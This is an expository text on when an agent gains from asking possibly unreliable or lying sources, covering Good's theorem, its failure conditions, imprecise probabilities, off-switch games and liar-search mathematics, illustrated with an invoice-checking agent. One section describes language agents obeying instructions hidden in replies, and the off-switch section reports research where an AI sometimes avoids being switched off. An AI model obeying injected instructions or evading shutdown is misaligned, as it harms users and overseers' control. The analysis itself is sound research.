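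What the source wants matters just as much. Random noise is a reasonable model when nobody gains from the agent's mistakes. If the source wants the agent to take one particular action, as a salesman wants a purchase, the agent should expect false answers only in states where the truth would prevent that action. The saboteur model is for sources who gain from any mistake, so it is too pessimistic for a salesman.

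An agent that isn't sure which model applies can average over them, because a fixed policy has a known payoff under each. Suppose it thinks there is an 80% chance that an honest clerk with a 10% error rate will pick up the phone, a 15% chance of a sales clerk who always says "genuine", and a 5% chance of a saboteur. Paying on "genuine" earns 5.4, −2 and −9 in the three cases, so the expected payoff is

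0.8 × 5.4 − 0.15 × 2 − 0.05 × 9 ≈ 3.6

The call is worth making if it costs less than that. Moving ten percentage points of probability from the honest clerk to the sales clerk lowers the call's value by 0.74, while moving them to the saboteur lowers it by 1.44, so doubt about the saboteur matters most. If the call costs 1, neither change would alter the decision to make it, so the agent can stop refining its model and make the call.

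## Checking whether asking could make the decision worse

In the cases so far, an agent that understood its source could lose only the price of the question by asking, because it could always ignore the answer. I. J. Good proved more generally in 1967 that free information never lowers an agent's expected payoff, provided the agent and its situation meet certain conditions. If a condition fails, free information can lower the expected payoff.

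### Good's theorem

As before, the agent has a prior p(s) over states, its actions have payoffs u(a, s), and it can hear a reply r before it acts. Let a* be the action it would choose without the reply.

1. After any reply, the best action given that reply does at least as well as a*, judged by the posterior: maxₐ Σₛ p(s | r) u(a, s) ≥ Σₛ p(s | r) u(a*, s).
2. Multiply both sides by p(r) and add up over all the replies. The left side becomes the expected payoff of deciding after the reply.
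3. On the right side, Σᵣ p(r) p(s | r) equals p(s), so the total is Σₛ p(s) u(a*, s), the expected payoff of acting now.

Deciding after the reply is therefore at least as good as acting now, and it is strictly better if some possible reply would make another action better than a*. Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can Free Evidence Be Bad?*, summarise the proof by noting that if you pick the largest number in each column of a table, the average of your picks is at least as large as the average of any single row.

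The theorem is about expected payoffs, so an agent can still be unlucky and hear something misleading. In the theorem, "free" means that hearing the reply doesn't change how good the outcomes are. Bradley and Steele give the example of someone who offers to tell you who the murderer is while you are deciding whether to read *Murder on the Orient Express*. The answer costs no money, but it isn't free in this sense because hearing it would spoil the book.

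The proof relies on these conditions:

- The agent's probabilities for each reply in each state describe how the source really behaves.
- The agent updates by conditionalization, which means that it adopts the posterior given by Bayes' rule, and then takes the best action by that posterior.
- It has a single probability for each possibility, not a range.
- It is free to ignore the reply. Every action is still available, and the reply influences the choice only by changing the agent's probabilities.
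- Asking doesn't change the state of the world or what other people do.

*Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) also lists a technical condition on priors over infinitely many possibilities, which doesn't matter for the examples here.

### A known risk of lying does no harm

The list doesn't include honesty. Neth's *Rational Aversion to Information* describes a charming stranger at a racetrack who offers an opinion on which horse will win. If you listen, you learn what the stranger said, not which horse will win. It is true that the stranger said it, even if the stranger is lying.

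The same goes for the phone call about the invoice. An agent that knows there is a 60% chance of a saboteur can ignore the answer and hold the invoice, which gives the same payoff of 0 as not calling. The naive agent lost 2.6 because it believed whatever it heard, so the saboteur could hurt it by lying every time.

Asking can make the decision worse when the agent underestimates the risk. An agent that puts the chance of a saboteur at 10% expects the call to be worth 5.4 and pays when it hears "genuine". If the true chance is 60%, calling instead loses 2.6 on average. The break-even point is 7/16, or about 44%, so the true chance could be four times the agent's estimate and calling would still not lose on average. A useful check is to calculate this break-even rate for the planned policy and consider whether the true rate could plausibly be higher. An adversary who knows that the agent relies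 on the phone has a reason to push the true rate up.

In *When Ignorance is Bliss*, Grünwald and Halpern (2014; first presented in 2004) show that an agent whose prior treats all possibilities alike can do worse than one that ignores the source, as long as it has only a few past cases to learn from. Suppose the accounts agent knows nothing about how often a source says "genuine" for genuine or fraudulent invoices, and treats every pair of rates as equally likely. With no past cases, it ignores the source. Then it sees one case in which the source said "genuine" and was right. By Grünwald and Halpern's formula, 4p/(p + 3), the next "genuine" raises the agent's probability that the invoice is genuine from 70% to 75.7%, just over the 75% it requires before paying.

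If the source is a sales clerk who says "genuine" about everything, the agent will now pay the next invoice whether or not it is genuine. It expects to earn about 0.3 by doing so, but will lose 2 on average. The theorem guarantees only that asking looks worthwhile under the agent's own prior, and this agent chose its prior for convenience. The problem shrinks as the agent sees more cases.

### Mistaking the message for the fact

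Das (2023) argues in *The Value of Biased Information* that free evidence can do harm even if the agent updates by Bayes' rule. The harm comes from what the agent takes itself to have learned.

Suppose you are 99% sure that a wall is red, and you allow a 1% chance that it is white with a red light shining on it. You have to choose between a bet that pays 1 if the wall is red and a flat payment of 0.995. The bet is worth 0.99, so you take the flat payment. If you look first, the wall will look red either way. If you count this as learning that the wall *is* red, you become certain and switch to the bet, which costs you 0.005 on average. You can predict this loss before you look, so you do better not to look.

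Evidence can do harm even when everything the agent learns is true, as an example from Das shows. You are 99% sure that a wall is both red and made of sandalwood. There is a 0.5% chance that it is white sandalwood under a red light, and a 0.5% chance that it is ordinary red wood with perfume on it. If it is white, you learn by smell that it is sandalwood and you don't learn that it is red, but you can't tell that anything is missing. Your confidence that the wall is both red and sandalwood rises to 100% if it is both, and to about 99.5% if it isn't. If the flat payment is 0.9925, you would take it before looking but turn it down afterward, whatever the wall is like. You lose 0.0025 on average by looking first.

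Good assumed that the agent gets exactly one of a list of distinct replies and can always tell which. Das's examples violate this assumption, and in both of them the agent's confidence goes up whatever happens. Das proves that whenever an inquiry is bound to raise the agent's confidence in some claim, there is a decision that the inquiry would make worse by the agent's current estimates. The agent can test for this problem by checking that its possible posteriors, weighted by their probabilities, average to its prior. With an invoice source that has a 10% error rate, the agent's confidence has a 66% chance of rising to 95% and a 34% chance of falling to 21%, which averages to the prior of 70%. If every reply would raise its confidence, or every reply would lower it, the agent has made a mistake somewhere.

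Das doesn't think you can solve this problem in general by updating only on the appearance. In this example, doing so would leave you at 99%, because "It looks red and smells of sandalwood" is true in all three cases. But people can misjudge even their own sensations, as when icy water feels scalding for a moment. And if an infant's evidence were only ever about appearances, she would need some reason, before any experience, to think that appearances aren't deceptive.

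These are serious objections to a theory of human knowledge, but they matter less to an accounts agent that keeps its messages. It can update on the fact that a particular message arrived, taking into account how often fraudsters send messages like that. It runs into the kind of problem Das describes if it records "the supplier's bank details have changed" as a fact when it only has an email claiming this.

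### Doubting that the agent will handle the answer well

Good's proof also requires the agent to be certain that it will update correctly. Neth shows that an agent that is unsure of this can be right to refuse free information, even if it would have updated perfectly.

In Neth's example, Ann knows that someone will toss a fair coin twice. She can bet on the second toss, winning 1 or losing 2, or she can decline. She should decline, because the bet is worth −0.5 on average. Now she can see the first toss before deciding. This can't help her, because the first toss doesn't affect the second, but she thinks there is a probability ε that she will then commit the gambler's fallacy, become confident that the coin is "due" to land the other way, and bet. Looking is therefore worth −ε/2.

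Neth then makes the first toss informative. The coin has an unknown bias, and Ann's probability that the second toss will match the first is 2/3. If she reasons well, she makes a small bet worth 1/3. If she overreacts, she makes a reckless bet worth −2. Looking is harmful if the chance of overreacting is above 1/7. (Neth has her become 90% sure when she overreacts. At exactly 90% the two bets look equally good to her, so she has to be slightly surer than that.)

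One could reply that the theorem is about rational agents and that Ann's future self is irrational. Neth answers that being rational now doesn't require her to be certain that she will be rational later. She could have a stroke, or remember having made the same mistake before. Neth adds that artificial agents can malfunction too.

This matters most for sources that have little to offer. Suppose the accounts agent has correctly decided to ignore a caller who is 60% likely to be a saboteur, but there is a probability ε that the caller will talk it into following his answers anyway. The call is then worth −2.6ε, which is negative for any ε above zero. A source with a 10% error rate has much more to offer. If a lapse means paying the invoice whatever the source says, the call is worth 5.4 − 7.4ε, which stays positive unless lapses are more than 73% likely. By the same reasoning, Neth argues that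 it can be sensible not to listen to manipulative people even if everything they say is true.

### Answers that carry instructions

The freedom to ignore an answer can fail more directly if the answer contains instructions as well as claims. This can happen to a language agent, which is a program built around a language model that reads text and acts on it. If the agent obeys an instruction hidden in a reply, its next action doesn't depend on its probabilities, so Good's proof no longer applies.

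Let h be the chance that a reply takes control in this way. If the answer is worth 5.4 when the agent stays in control and a takeover costs H, asking is worth

5.4(1 − h) − hH

If the worst outcome is a loss of 30 on this invoice, asking is worthwhile as long as h is below about 15%. But the loss can extend beyond the decision the agent was asking about. If the agent also has access to an account holding 1,000, and an instruction could make it send all of that away, h has to be below about 0.5%. Removing that access before the agent reads the reply raises the threshold back to about 15%. Experiments have to measure how often language agents obey such instructions.

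### When other people react to the question

Ignoring an answer doesn't undo the effects of asking. Suppose investigators are close to recovering 20 that the same fraudster stole earlier. If the invoice is fraudulent, which has probability 0.3, a phone call about it would warn him in time to hide the money, so calling costs 6 on average. A perfect answer is worth 7, so the call still gains 1 on average, but an answer from a source with a 10% error rate is worth only 5.4, so the call loses 0.6.

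A question can also do harm by changing what other people expect the agent to do. Wheeler's *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too* uses an example from a textbook by the game theorist Martin Osborne, retold here as a story about contracts. A buyer offers a supplier either a fair contract or one of two sharp ones. Only one of the sharp contracts exploits the supplier, and it is equally likely to be either. The supplier doesn't see which contract the buyer has picked and has to decide whether to trust the buyer or take precautions.

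| The buyer's payoff | Fair contract | Sharp contract that works | Sharp contract that fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier trusts | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Supplier takes precautions | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0 |

The supplier gets 2 by trusting a buyer who offers the fair contract, 0 by trusting one who offers a sharp contract, and 1 by taking precautions. A buyer who doesn't know which sharp contract works expects only 1.5 from guessing, so he offers the fair one. The supplier expects this and trusts him, and both get 2. If the buyer finds out which sharp contract works, he will use it. A supplier who knows he has found out takes precautions, and the buyer gets 0.3 instead of 2.

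The buyer loses because the supplier knows he has the information and he can't credibly promise not to use it. If he had learned it secretly, the supplier would still have trusted him and he would have made 3. Before asking, an agent should therefore consider who will find out that it asked and what they will do about it.

In another simple case, two companies know that one of them will lose 100 to fraud, with equal chances, and they plan to insure each other by signing an agreement to share the loss. If someone announces the victim before they sign, the lucky company refuses to sign and the other bears the whole loss. If both dislike risk, then before the announcement both would prefer not to learn the victim until they have signed. London and Mohseni credit Jack Hirshleifer (1971) with showing that other people's responses to information can make everyone worse off. They credit Teddy Seidenfeld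 (2009) with isolating a separate problem, that the probabilities of the states may depend on what the agent does.

### A source of wholly unknown honesty

Suppose a bet on a fair coin pays 2 on heads and loses 1 on tails. Someone who has seen the result offers to report it before the agent decides whether to bet. The agent has no idea how honest this person is and doesn't want to invent a number, so it treats every probability of a true report, from 0 to 1, as possible.

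Without the report, the probability of heads is 1/2 and the bet is worth 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. If the report is "heads", the probability of heads is the probability that the report is true, which could be anything from 0 to 1. If the report is "tails", the probability of heads could also be anything from 0 to 1. After either report, the bet's expected payoff could therefore be anything from −1 to 2.

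After either report, an agent that follows the maximin rule refuses the bet because the worst case is −1. It can predict this refusal, so it knows that hearing the report will leave it with 0, and it would give up as much as 0.5 to avoid hearing it.

Statisticians call this spreading of a probability "dilation". The agent refuses this bet whenever its range for the source's honesty extends below 1/3 and above 2/3, which doesn't require total ignorance. In an example with larger stakes, an accounts agent that is 90% sure an invoice is genuine expects to earn 6 by paying it. If it followed this rule, it would give up as much as 6 to avoid a phone call from a stranger.

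Osborne wrote that extra information can hurt only in games, because a person deciding alone can always ignore it. Wheeler argues against this, using an example of dilation from Seidenfeld. The agent in that example has a bet worth 0, learns how a fair coin landed, and then prefers a certain loss of 0.50 to the same bet.

If the agent could commit beforehand to bet regardless of what the report says, it would get 0.5 on average at every possible level of honesty. Grünwald and Halpern prove that ignoring the observation is the best maximin policy whenever the agent knows the overall probability of the outcome and nothing about how the observation relates to it. Their example is a doctor who is deciding between flu and tuberculosis and learns the patient's address. The address may be relevant, but a doctor who has no idea how will often ignore it. If the doctor knows something about the connection,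 ignoring the address is not always the best policy.

The agent's plan before the report therefore conflicts with its choice afterwards. In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Updating Sets of Probabilities* (2007), Grünwald and Halpern explain this by imagining an opponent who picks the true probabilities from the agent's range. If the opponent must pick before the report arrives, the agent should stick to its plan and bet. If he can pick afterwards, the report helps him too, and the agent should refuse to bet.

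A liar on the phone fits the earlier timing, because his honesty and the state of the invoice are both settled by the time he has answered. A fraudster who can swap the bank details after the supplier has confirmed them is closer to the later timing. The maximin agent that phoned about the invoice chose its whole policy before the call, so the call never had negative value.

Joseph Kadane, Mark Schervish and Teddy Seidenfeld drew a more general conclusion in 2008, in a passage that Neth quotes. The only theory of rational choice they knew of that never requires or permits paying to avoid free data was the standard Bayesian theory with a single well-behaved prior. They left open whether a theory ought to meet that standard. An agent with a single prior has no difficulty with the coin. If it thinks the source is as likely to lie as to tell the truth, the report changes nothing and it takes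 the bet.

Bradley and Steele want to keep ranges of probabilities, and they blame the maximin rule. They picture the range as a committee whose members each hold one of the probabilities. In the coin example, a member who is sure the source is honest values the report at 0.5, because she would bet only if it said "heads" and would make 1 on average instead of 0.5. A member who is sure the source always lies gives it the same value, because he would bet only if it said "tails". Each would want to hear the report if they could then decide alone. They agree to avoid it only because they know the committee will follow its most pessimistic member.

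Their alternative rule forbids an option only if every member expects some other option to do better. After the report, betting and not betting are both allowed. Before it, the member who trusts the source can't tell what the committee will do, so hearing the report could be worth anything from −0.5 to 1 to her. Not hearing it is worth 0.5, or slightly less if the agent has to pay to avoid it. That is within the range, so hearing and not hearing are both allowed. Bradley and Steele prove that under this rule hearing free evidence is always allowed, though avoiding it may be too. They argue that no plausible rule for ranges of probabilities can do better.

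This removes the absurd requirement to pay to stay ignorant, but it doesn't settle whether the agent should make the call. To choose, the agent still needs something else, such as a best guess about the source's honesty or a policy it fixes in advance and can keep to.

### Handing over the whole decision

An agent can go further than asking and let the source decide. The standard model of this comes from *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016). A robot is considering an action but isn't sure whether the person it works for would want it. It can go ahead, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait for the person to either let it proceed or switch it off.

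If the person always makes the right choice, waiting is the same as asking a perfect source and following the answer, so by Good's theorem waiting can't be worse than the alternatives. An accounts agent earns 7 on average if it proposes each payment to a perfect reviewer, compared with 0 if it decides alone.

Real reviewers make mistakes, and an agent that has handed over the decision has to accept them. If the reviewer is wrong with probability e, deferring earns 7 − 16e, which falls as e rises and is negative once e exceeds 7/16. How accurate the reviewer must be for deferring to help depends on how sure the agent already is.

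| Agent's probability that the invoice is genuine | Payoff of deciding alone | Payoff of deferring | Deferring is better if the reviewer's error rate is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0 | 7 − 16e | 44% |
| 0.75 | 0 | 7.5 − 15e | 50% |
| 0.90 | 6 | 9 − 12e | 25% |
| 0.99 | 9.6 | 9.9 − 10.2e | 3% |

An agent that is certain about what people want has no reason to defer to anyone who ever makes a mistake, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue for building agents that are uncertain about it.

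The kind of mistake also matters. At the original prior, the agent is left with −2 if the reviewer approves everything and 0 if the reviewer blocks everything. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) drops the original model's specific assumptions about the robot's beliefs and the person's errors, which it describes as unrealistic. It proves that for any beliefs and any pattern of errors, the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. Five numbers are also enough for the invoice decision: the prior, the gain, the loss, and the reviewer's error rates on genuine and on fraudulent invoices.

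Deferring can be a bad idea even if the person reasons perfectly. Suppose the agent has matched the account number to earlier payments and is 95% sure that the invoice is genuine. The reviewer, who can't see the match, is 70% sure and blocks the payment. Deferring earns 0, and paying would have earned 8. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) studies cases where the two sides know different things. It finds that an AI system helping a perfectly rational person should sometimes avoid being switched off if the only goal is their shared payoff. Letting the two communicate never lowers that payoff, but if they can exchange only a limited amount, the best joint plan may have the system defer less often than it would without communication. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) criticises an earlier reformulation because its robot never learns what the person wants,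 and instead treats the problem as signalling between the robot and the person.

By an agent's own estimates, asking the reviewer and keeping the final say is never worse than deferring, so the case for deferring rests on the possibility that those estimates are wrong. Suppose an agent is 99% sure that an invoice is genuine and the reviewer has a 10% error rate. If the agent's confidence is justified, making it defer lowers the expected payoff by about 0.7. If invoices like this one are genuine only 70% of the time, deferring raises the expected payoff by 7.4, from -2 to 5.4. A designer who thinks there is more than about a 9% chance that the agent is overconfident in this way should make it defer.

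## Asking a series of questions when some answers may be lies

An agent that can ask more than once can check the answers against each other. How much this helps depends on how often the source can lie. If the agent knows an upper limit on the number or fraction of false answers, called a lie budget, it can often work out the truth with certainty, even if the source picks the worst moments to lie. Without a limit, more questions to the same source may add nothing.

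### The Rényi–Ulam game

Mathematicians study this problem as a game. A responder thinks of one of n items, and a questioner has to identify it by asking yes-or-no questions about any set of items ("Is it one of these?"). The responder may lie at most k times, and both players know n and k. Alfréd Rényi described a version in 1961. Stanisław Ulam came up with the game independently and asked how many questions it takes to find a number between one and a million if one answer may be a lie. Andrzej Pelc proved in 1987 that it takes 25, and *A Simple Solution to Ulam's Liar Game with One Lie* (Osthus and Watkinson, 2007) gives a short proof.

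You can get a lower limit on the number of questions by counting. Suppose the responder may lie once, and the questioner has a plan of q questions, each of which can depend on the earlier answers. For any one item, the responder can behave in q + 1 ways: tell the truth throughout, or lie in exactly one of the q answers. Each way produces a different string of answers. Strings that belong to different items must also differ, or the questioner couldn't tell the items apart. The plan therefore needs n(q + 1) different strings, and only 2^q strings of q yes-or-no answers exist, so

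n(q + 1) ≤ 2^q

For a million items, 24 questions are too few, because 25 million is more than 2^24, which is about 16.8 million. With 25 questions, 26 million is less than 2^25, which is about 33.6 million.

If the responder may lie up to k times, q + 1 becomes the number of ways to place up to k lies among q answers. For a million items, this gives at least 29 questions for two lies and 33 for three. The obvious method, which *Robust and adaptive search* (Disser and Kratsch, 2017) mentions as a starting point, is to ask each question of an ordinary search 2k + 1 times and take the majority answer. That takes 60 questions for one lie, 100 for two and 140 for three.

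Lies can add this few questions because the only extra information the questioner needs is which answers were lies. *The entropy of lies* (2018) points out that identifying the item also reveals the positions of the lies. With 25 questions and at most one lie, there are 26 possibilities: one of the 25 answers was a lie, or none was. Distinguishing among them takes 4.7 bits of extra information, which the questioner gets with five extra questions.

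### Choosing the next question

The counting argument also leads to a rule for choosing questions. Elwyn Berlekamp gave each item a weight, which is the number of ways the responder could still place his remaining lies if that item were the right one. Suppose he may lie once and j questions are left:

- An item that fits every answer so far has weight j + 1.
- An item that contradicts one answer has weight 1. If it is the right item, the responder has used up his lie and has to tell the truth from now on.
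- An item that contradicts two answers is impossible and has weight 0.

The total weight is the number of ways the game could continue. Each continuation begins with either "yes" or "no", so the next question splits the total between the two answers. *The Rényi-Ulam Pathological Liar Game with a Fixed Number of Lies* (Ellis, Ponomarenko and Yan, 2004) calls this conservation of weight. If the total is more than 2^j, the questioner can't be sure of finishing in j questions, because the responder can always give the answer that leaves at least half the weight. The questioner should therefore pick the question that splits the weight as evenly as possible.

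Sometimes no question splits the weight well enough. With three items and four questions, the total weight is 3 × 5 = 15, which is within the limit of 16. But any useful first question separates one item from the other two. If the answer points to the pair, the remaining weight is 4 + 4 + 1 = 9, which exceeds the limit of 8 for three questions. Three items therefore need five questions, even though the counting bound allows four.

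*On the Multi-Interval Ulam-Rényi Game* (Cicalese and Rossi, 2017) reports that, for any fixed number of lies, the questioner can meet the counting bound whenever n is a power of two, with finitely many exceptions. But meeting the bound may require questions about awkward sets of items. Even with one lie, questions of the form "Is it at most x?" aren't always enough.

### Four items and a million items

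Suppose the agent wants to know which of four bank accounts, A, B, C or D, a supplier uses, and at most one answer will be false. Without lies, this would take two questions. With one possible lie, four questions are too few because 4 × 5 = 20 is more than 16. Five are enough:

1. The agent asks, "Is it A or B?" Suppose the answer is "yes". A and B now have weight 5 each, and C and D have weight 1 each. The total is 12, and the limit is 16.
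2. It asks, "Is it A or C?" Suppose the answer is "yes" again. A has weight 4, B and C have weight 1 each, and D is impossible. The total is 6, and the limit is 8.
3. It asks, "Is it A?" If the answer is "yes", B and C have each contradicted two answers, so the account is A.
4. If the answer is "no", then A, B and C each contradict exactly one answer, so the source has used its lie. The agent can find the right account with at most two more questions.

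If the first two answers are different, the same plan works with the letters swapped. The agent needs three questions if the source is honest and at most five if it lies. Asking two ordinary questions twice each, with a tie-break if the answers disagree, also takes at most five questions, but it takes four with an honest source.

Repeating questions becomes less efficient than other strategies as the number of items grows. To find a number up to a million, Osthus and Watkinson's questioner first asks for each of its 20 binary digits. One number then fits every answer, and at most 20 others contradict exactly one answer, because each differs from the first number in one digit. With five questions left, the weight is 6 + 20 = 26, and the limit is 32. The questioner then asks whether the target is the number that fits every answer or one of eight of the others. Either answer leaves a weight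 of 13, and the limit is 16. By continuing to balance the weights, the questioner identifies the target by the 25th question.

Asking for every digit twice would take up to 41 questions, including one tie-break. The 25-question plan is shorter because its last five questions check all 20 digits together.

### Lies limited to a fraction of the answers

Assuming a fixed number of lies makes sense for a short exchange, but a source that answers hundreds of questions may tell more lies. In *Three Thresholds for a Liar*, Spencer and Winkler (1992) therefore limit the fraction of answers that are false. They found that the largest fraction at which the questioner can still find the right answer depends on the exact rule.

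| Rule on the liar | How the agent asks | The agent can identify the item if the fraction is below |
|---|---|---|
| At every point in the game, at most this fraction of the answers so far are false | One question at a time | 1/2 |
| At most this fraction of all the answers are false by the end | One question at a time | 1/3 |
| At most this fraction of all the answers are false by the end | All questions submitted before the first answer | 1/4 |

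Below these thresholds, the number of questions needed grows only in proportion to log n. Dhagat, Gács and Winkler (2004), in *On Playing "Twenty Questions" with a Liar*, state when the liar wins however many questions he is asked. In the first row, he wins if the fraction of lies allowed is at least 1/2 and there are at least three items; in the second, if it is at least 1/3 and there are at least five items; and in the third, if it is above 1/4 and there are enough items.

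The rule in the first row says that at every point, fewer than half of the answers so far can be false, so the first answer has to be true. A single yes-or-no question about the invoice would then be enough. The rule might suit a source that has to build up a good record before it can get away with a lie, but not a fraudster who lies in his first answer.

The 1/3 threshold goes back to Berlekamp's 1964 thesis on sending messages through an unreliable channel, *Block coding with noiseless feedback*. Gupta and Zhang (2024) explain how the liar wins in *List Decoding Bounds for Binary Codes with Noiseless Feedback*. He keeps three items possible and counts how many answers each one contradicts. A question can separate at most one of the three from the other two, so he gives the answer that fits at least two of them. The sum of the three counts then rises by at most one per question.

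Once the second-lowest count reaches q/3, he always gives the answer that fits the item with that count. The two highest counts now add up to at least 2q/3, so the lowest count can't pass q/3 even if every remaining answer contradicts the item it belongs to. At the end, two items each contradict at most a third of the answers, and either could be the right one.

If the agent has to submit all its questions in advance, the liar needs fewer lies to keep it from identifying the right item. When there are many items, any one question separates at most slightly more than half of all pairs, so for some pair, at most about half of the questions separate the two items. The liar answers half of those questions in favour of each item and answers the rest in a way that fits both. Each item then contradicts at most about a quarter of the answers. An agent that asked one question at a time would notice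 which two items were left and concentrate on telling them apart.

The choice of questions matters too. Dhagat and colleagues show that if a fifth of the answers can be false, an agent that asks only for single binary digits can never handle more than 16 items, because the liar can spend all his lies on one digit. They also describe a better strategy, which works for any fraction below 1/3:

1. The agent keeps a range that it believes contains the item, and asks whether the item is in the left half.
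2. If the answer is "yes", it moves to that half. If not, it asks about the right half.
3. If the answer is "no" again, these two answers contradict the one that led the agent to this range. At least one of the three is false, so it throws out all three and returns to the previous range.

The liar must tell at least one lie for every three answers the agent discards, so he runs out of lies if fewer than a third of his answers can be false. If a fifth can be false, this strategy finds one item among a million in about 100 questions.

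Narrowing the list to two items is enough if both call for the same action. Gupta and Zhang prove that an agent can always get that far if less than 3/7 of the answers, about 43%, are false. If there are only two possibilities to begin with, such as a genuine or fraudulent invoice, the agent can ask the same question repeatedly and trust the majority as long as fewer than half of the answers are false.

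### Random errors are easier to handle

If errors are random and independent, the agent can succeed at any known error rate below one half, though it can never be certain. The standard method is a noisy version of binary search, which finds an item in an ordered list by repeatedly asking which side of some point it is on. Dereniowski, Łukasiewicz and Uznański (2021), in *Noisy searching*, give every item a weight that acts as its probability. After each answer, they multiply an item's weight by 1 − e if the item fits the answer and by e if it doesn't, where e is the error rate. An item that contradicts many answers therefore becomes unlikely but is never ruled out.

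Each answer supplies at most I(e) = 1 + e log₂ e + (1 − e) log₂(1 − e) bits, so finding one of n items takes at least about log₂ n / I(e) questions. Gu and Xu (2023), in *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting*, give a more exact figure. To be wrong with probability at most δ, the agent needs an average of about

(1 − δ) log₂ n / I(e) + 2 log₂(1/δ) / ((1 − 2e) log₂((1 − e)/e))

questions. They prove that this number is both necessary and sufficient, apart from terms that become relatively unimportant as n grows. The second part is the cost of making two comparisons that are each wrong with probability at most δ.

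The table applies this formula to a million items and a 1% chance of a wrong result. In the last column, the agent asks one question at a time, and at most the given fraction of all answers in the game can be lies.

| Fraction of false answers | Questions needed if errors are random | Can the agent be certain if a liar chooses which answers are false? |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | About 42 | Yes |
| 33.3% (exactly 1/3) | About 280 | No |
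| 40% | About 790 | No |
| 45% | About 3,200 | No |

When 40% of answers are false, random errors mean that many more questions are needed, but a liar makes the task impossible because he can direct his false answers at the few items that matter. Random errors fall on all the items and average out. *Sharp Noisy Binary Search with Monotonic Probabilities* (2023) extends the calculation to sources that make one kind of random error more often than the other.

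A strategy that works against a liar also works against random errors, provided they are less frequent than the lies it tolerates. Peczarski (2018) proves in *Strategy in Ulam's Game and Tree Code Give Error-Resistant Protocols* that the chance of failure against such errors shrinks exponentially with the number of questions. But a strategy that works against random errors may fail against a liar, so an agent that isn't sure which kind of source it has is safer planning for a liar, if it can ask the extra questions this requires.

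Errors can also be random but come in runs, as when a clerk has the wrong file open. Xu (2026), in *Local Search with Correlated Randomness*, studies errors that can depend on earlier events, so that once a run of wrong answers begins, it may even be certain to continue. The model requires only that the whole record contain enough randomness. A search that keeps checking its position and backs up when a check fails can then reach any chosen level of reliability, although Xu doesn't know whether less randomness would be enough. Close to the required amount, Xu's limit on the number of questions grows with the cube of the search's depth instead of in proportion to it. Restarting the search doesn't provide fresh randomness, so an agent that restarts during a run of errors can get more wrong answers.

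### Asking only until the decision is settled

An agent that has to act doesn't always need to identify the item. *Near Optimal Bayesian Active Learning for Decision Making* (2014) groups the possibilities into decision regions, each containing all those in which a particular action would succeed. The agent picks questions that will quickly narrow the remaining possibilities to one region. It stops asking as soon as they all fall within one region, a rule that *Adaptive Submodular Ranking and Routing* (2016) also uses.

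Checking one possible answer can take far fewer questions than finding the right one. Suppose the supplier's real account is one of a million, and the agent should pay if it matches the number printed on the invoice. If one answer may be false, finding the account would take 25 questions, while checking the printed number by asking "Is it this one?" takes at most three.

The invoice decision works the same way. The agent asks whether the invoice is genuine, and then asks again. With at most one lie, two matching answers must be true. If they differ, the source has used its lie and the third answer must be true. The agent always learns the truth, which is worth 7, so if each asking costs c, the whole exchange is worth at least

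7 − 3c

The agent should therefore ask if c is below about 2.3. The source's lie costs it only one extra asking.

If the agent could ask only twice, the source could keep it from learning anything by answering "genuine" once and "fraudulent" once, in random order, whatever the truth is. The source would be lying exactly once either way. This is another case where questions are useful only in combination.

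With k possible lies, the agent may need to ask 2k + 1 questions, and *Lower bounds for finding the maximum and minimum elements with k lies* (2011) proves that no choice of questions can guarantee the right answer with fewer. If each question reduces the value of the exchange by 1, the exchange is worth at least 4 with one possible lie, 2 with two and 0 with three.

If errors are random, the agent never reaches certainty and has to weigh its remaining doubt against the cost of asking again. Suppose each answer has an independent 10% chance of being wrong and each question costs 1. After one "genuine" answer, the agent is 95% sure the invoice is genuine, and paying it has an expected payoff of 8.2. Asking again would lower this to about 8.1 after the cost, so the agent should pay. After one "fraudulent" answer, the probability that the invoice is genuine is 21%, and holding has a payoff of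 0. The next answer has a 26% chance of being "genuine", which would return the probability to 70%, where continuing is worth about 4.5. Asking again is therefore worth about 0.26 × 4.5, or 1.2, slightly more than it costs.

So the agent should pay if the first answer is "genuine", but hold only after two "fraudulent" answers in a row. If a "genuine" follows a "fraudulent", the agent is back where it started and should ask again. This policy is worth 4.46, compared with 4.4 for asking once, so most of the value comes from the first answer.

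If the agent wants a fixed level of confidence instead, it can use Gu and Xu's rule, which is to repeat one question and update its probability after each answer until the probability passes a chosen threshold. If it starts at 50% and the error rate is 10%, it needs to ask at most 3.75 times on average to become 99% sure.

### When repeating the question doesn't help

Repeating a question works if the source can lie only a limited number of times, because it eventually runs out of lies. It also works if the source's errors are independent, because they tend to cancel out. But a source with no limit on its lies can give the same false answer every time. It can also answer different questions consistently by saying whatever an honest source would say if the invoice were genuine. The agent may catch a careless liar in a contradiction, but it can't count on this if the source knows the facts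 and keeps its answers consistent.

In the earlier example of a phone line that a saboteur may have taken over, one answer is worth 7 − 16 × 0.3 = 2.2 if the chance of a saboteur is 30%. If each answer instead had an independent 30% chance of being wrong, the majority of three answers would be wrong only 22% of the time and would be worth 3.5. But if the same person answers every time, three matching answers are worth no more than one, so the agent is worse off if the extra questions take any time or effort.

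Treating the answers as independent would also make the agent too confident. After hearing "genuine" three times, it would put the probability that the invoice is genuine at 97%. If the saboteur always lies, the correct figure is 84%. If the agent required 90% confidence to approve a payment, it would approve one it should have held.

Honest sources can have the same problem. Rereading a document that contains a misprint will give the same wrong number. Gu and Xu mention research on sorting a list when each pair of items can be compared only once. If some comparisons are wrong, no method can reliably put the whole list in the right order, however low the error rate is. In such cases, the agent needs a different source or a way to check the answer.

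### Underestimating the number of lies

If an agent plans for one lie and the source can tell two, it may reach the wrong conclusion without noticing. In the invoice example, the source twice calls a fraudulent invoice genuine, and the agent pays it. In the search for one of a million numbers, two lies about the digits make the agent rule out the right number. It can then get true answers to all its remaining questions and still settle on a wrong number.

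Suppose each asking costs 1, and the agent plans for one lie, so it stops as soon as two answers agree. If it is right about the budget, it ends up with at least 4. If the source has two lies and wants to do as much harm as possible, it can lie, tell the truth once to waste an asking, and lie again. The agent then averages −9 from its decision and pays 3 for the questions, for a total of −12. Let b be the probability that the source has a second lie. In the worst case, the plan is worth

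4(1 − b) − 12b = 4 − 16b

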